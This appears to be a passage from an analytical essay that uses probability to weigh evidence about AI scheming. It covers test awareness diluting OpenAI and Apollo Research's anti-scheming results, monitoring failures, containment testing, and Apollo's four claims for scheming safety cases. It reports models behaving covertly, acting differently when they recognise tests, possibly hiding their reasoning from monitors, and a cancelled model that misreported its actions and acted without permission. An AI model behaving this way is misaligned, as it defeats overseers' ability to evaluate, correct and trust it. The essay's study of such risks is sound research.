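The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems scheme, or covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Special training reduced the rate of covert behaviour in OpenAI's model o3 from about 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness lowered the rate. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

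A simple calculation shows how much could disappear. Suppose the trained model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and recognises a share s of the tests. Its rate in the remaining tests is then:

0.4% / (1 − s)

If the model recognises half the tests, the rate on the tests it doesn't recognise is 0.8%, still far below 13%. If it recognises 90%, that rate is 4%. Recognition could account for the whole improvement only if the model recognised about 97% of the tests, which would put the rate back at 13%. This makes the undercutting defeater measurable. On these assumptions, a critic who thinks the training achieved nothing has to claim that the model recognised nearly every test.

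The weak point is how researchers measure s. They usually look for statements in a model's written reasoning that it is being tested, but a model might recognise a test without writing that it has, which would make the measured share too low. The tests a model fails to recognise may also differ from real use in other ways. OpenAI acknowledged that its results with Apollo Research depended on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning, and wrote that the field was "unprepared" for models that recognise tests but whose reasoning nobody can follow. OpenAI later wrote on its alignment research site that awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. This is a reason to lower confidence in earlier results of this kind, even if nobody has checked whether the models recognised those particular tests.

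Comparing models avoids part of the problem. In July 2026, Apollo Research assessed GPT-5.6 Sol and found no evidence that it posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models (*Scheming research*). If all the models recognise tests equally often, this finding may hold even though the measured rates of scheming are too low for each of them. But if GPT-5.6 Sol recognises tests more often than the others, the comparison may miss a higher risk.

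Risk can also grow a lot over a series of such comparisons, even if every assessment is correct. If each new model carries 20% more risk than the last, and nobody counts 20% as a substantial increase, the risk after ten new models is about six times as high as at the start (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). Developers can avoid this by comparing each model with a fixed limit as well as with its predecessor.

### Honest revision and rescuing a conclusion

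When a premise fails, someone who relied on it may want to keep the conclusion by adding a new premise. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that her monitoring is reliable, but it then misses an attack. She answers that the attack was very unusual and that her monitoring is reliable against all other kinds.

That may be true, but it has a price. Suppose reliable monitoring would have a 2% chance of meeting an attack unusual enough to get past it, and unreliable monitoring would have a 50% chance of missing an attack. By Bayes's rule:

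P(reliable | missed attack) = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.10) ≈ 0.26

She can still believe that if the monitoring is reliable, the attack was unusual, but she can no longer be 90% sure that the monitoring is reliable. If a second attack gets through and she explains it the same way, her credence that the monitoring is reliable should fall to about 1.4%. People who defend a conclusion this way usually add the improbable premise without lowering their confidence in the conclusion.

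The developer's credence falls less if there were reasons for the new premise before the failure, because the failure was then less surprising. If she had written in her safety case that monitoring might miss one unusual kind of attack, and gave this a 20% chance, her credence would fall only to 78%. A new premise is also easier to defend if people can check its consequences. The philosopher Imre Lakatos distinguished changes to a theory that lead to successful new predictions from changes that only explain away its failures. The claim that the attack was unusual implies that monitoring will catch ordinary attacks, which the developer can test by staging some.

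OpenAI faced a choice of this kind after the Hugging Face attack refuted the premise that isolation alone would contain a model. It paused some uses of its frontier models in research and raised its security standards, at what it called great cost. By November, according to OpenAI, it was relying more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it has the least evidence that a model behaves as intended, and more on the model's own behaviour as the model gained wider access.

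OpenAI's new premises can be tested, although one could suspect that it adopted them to keep its conclusion that it can train and release frontier models safely. It has teams of its strongest models try to get past the containment, and if they succeeded, that would count against the premise that containment works. OpenAI has also accepted delays. But outsiders mainly see OpenAI's own account of these tests, so they have less reason than OpenAI to believe the new premises.

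In another case, OpenAI withdrew the conclusion. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by thezvi, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra but found that it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The model was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking the user for permission. OpenAI cancelled the release rather than argue that these faults were minor or that monitoring would catch them, and said it hoped to train future models from the same base. This decision keeps the premise that the base model is useful but gives up the premise that this training made it safe enough to release, which is the one the test results counted against.

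Arguments for danger can be rescued in the same way. Carlsmith recalls someone who would accept empirical evidence that AI was dangerous but only theoretical arguments that it was safe. This policy counts alarming test results but not reassuring ones, which violates conservation of expected evidence. Some dangers might give no warning, because a capable system could behave well until it no longer had to. But if good behaviour in tests is equally likely from safe and dangerous systems, then so is bad behaviour, since the two probabilities add up to 1 for each kind of system. Bad behaviour then can't count as evidence of danger.

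### Four claims published before an assessment

People can make rescues harder by publishing the premises before anyone tests them. On 8 November 2026, Apollo Research published a post on four claims that it thinks every safety case about scheming must make. Eight days later, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months working inside OpenAI to examine them. thezvi quotes the claims, in which "subversion" means that a model covertly works against its developers' intentions:

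1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Since the claims are public, neither Apollo Research nor OpenAI can easily decide afterwards that an unfavourable result concerned something else. The wording still leaves some room for dispute about whether an evaluation was "strong".

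The claims do not carry equal weight, because the evidence for claims 2 and 3 depends largely on claim 4. Suppose OpenAI's records contain no sign of attempted subversion during internal use. If monitoring would have detected an attempt with probability 0.9, such records are ten times as probable if no attempt occurred as if one did. If the detection probability was 0.3, the ratio is only 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Discovering that models can hide their reasoning would therefore weaken the evidence for claim 3, even without showing that any model had attempted subversion. It would also weaken claim 2, since testers might not notice subversion when it occurred.

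Claim 1, by contrast, mostly affects the credence a reader should start with in the other three. If training did reward subversion, that is a reason to expect it and to look harder for it, but the model might not have learned it. The model might also have acquired the tendency in some other way, even if training did not reward it.

How much the assessment can change anyone's mind depends on what Apollo Research can examine. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with employees not on an approved list. None of the four participating organisations can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

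By early December, the scope was in dispute. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). If Meinke is right, a favourable report would support claim 1 only for that part of the training. It wouldn't justify more confidence in claims 2, 3 and 4, which nobody would have tested.

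According to thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how the missing information limits its conclusions.

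That permission often lets readers tell why a report mentions no subversion. The assessors may have looked and found none, found something they couldn't publish, or had no access to the relevant records. A refusal to confirm a finding is also weak evidence that the finding was damaging. If OpenAI would refuse to confirm a damaging finding half the time and a harmless one a quarter of the time, a refusal doubles the odds that the finding was damaging. It isn't proof, because companies also have ordinary reasons to keep information confidential.
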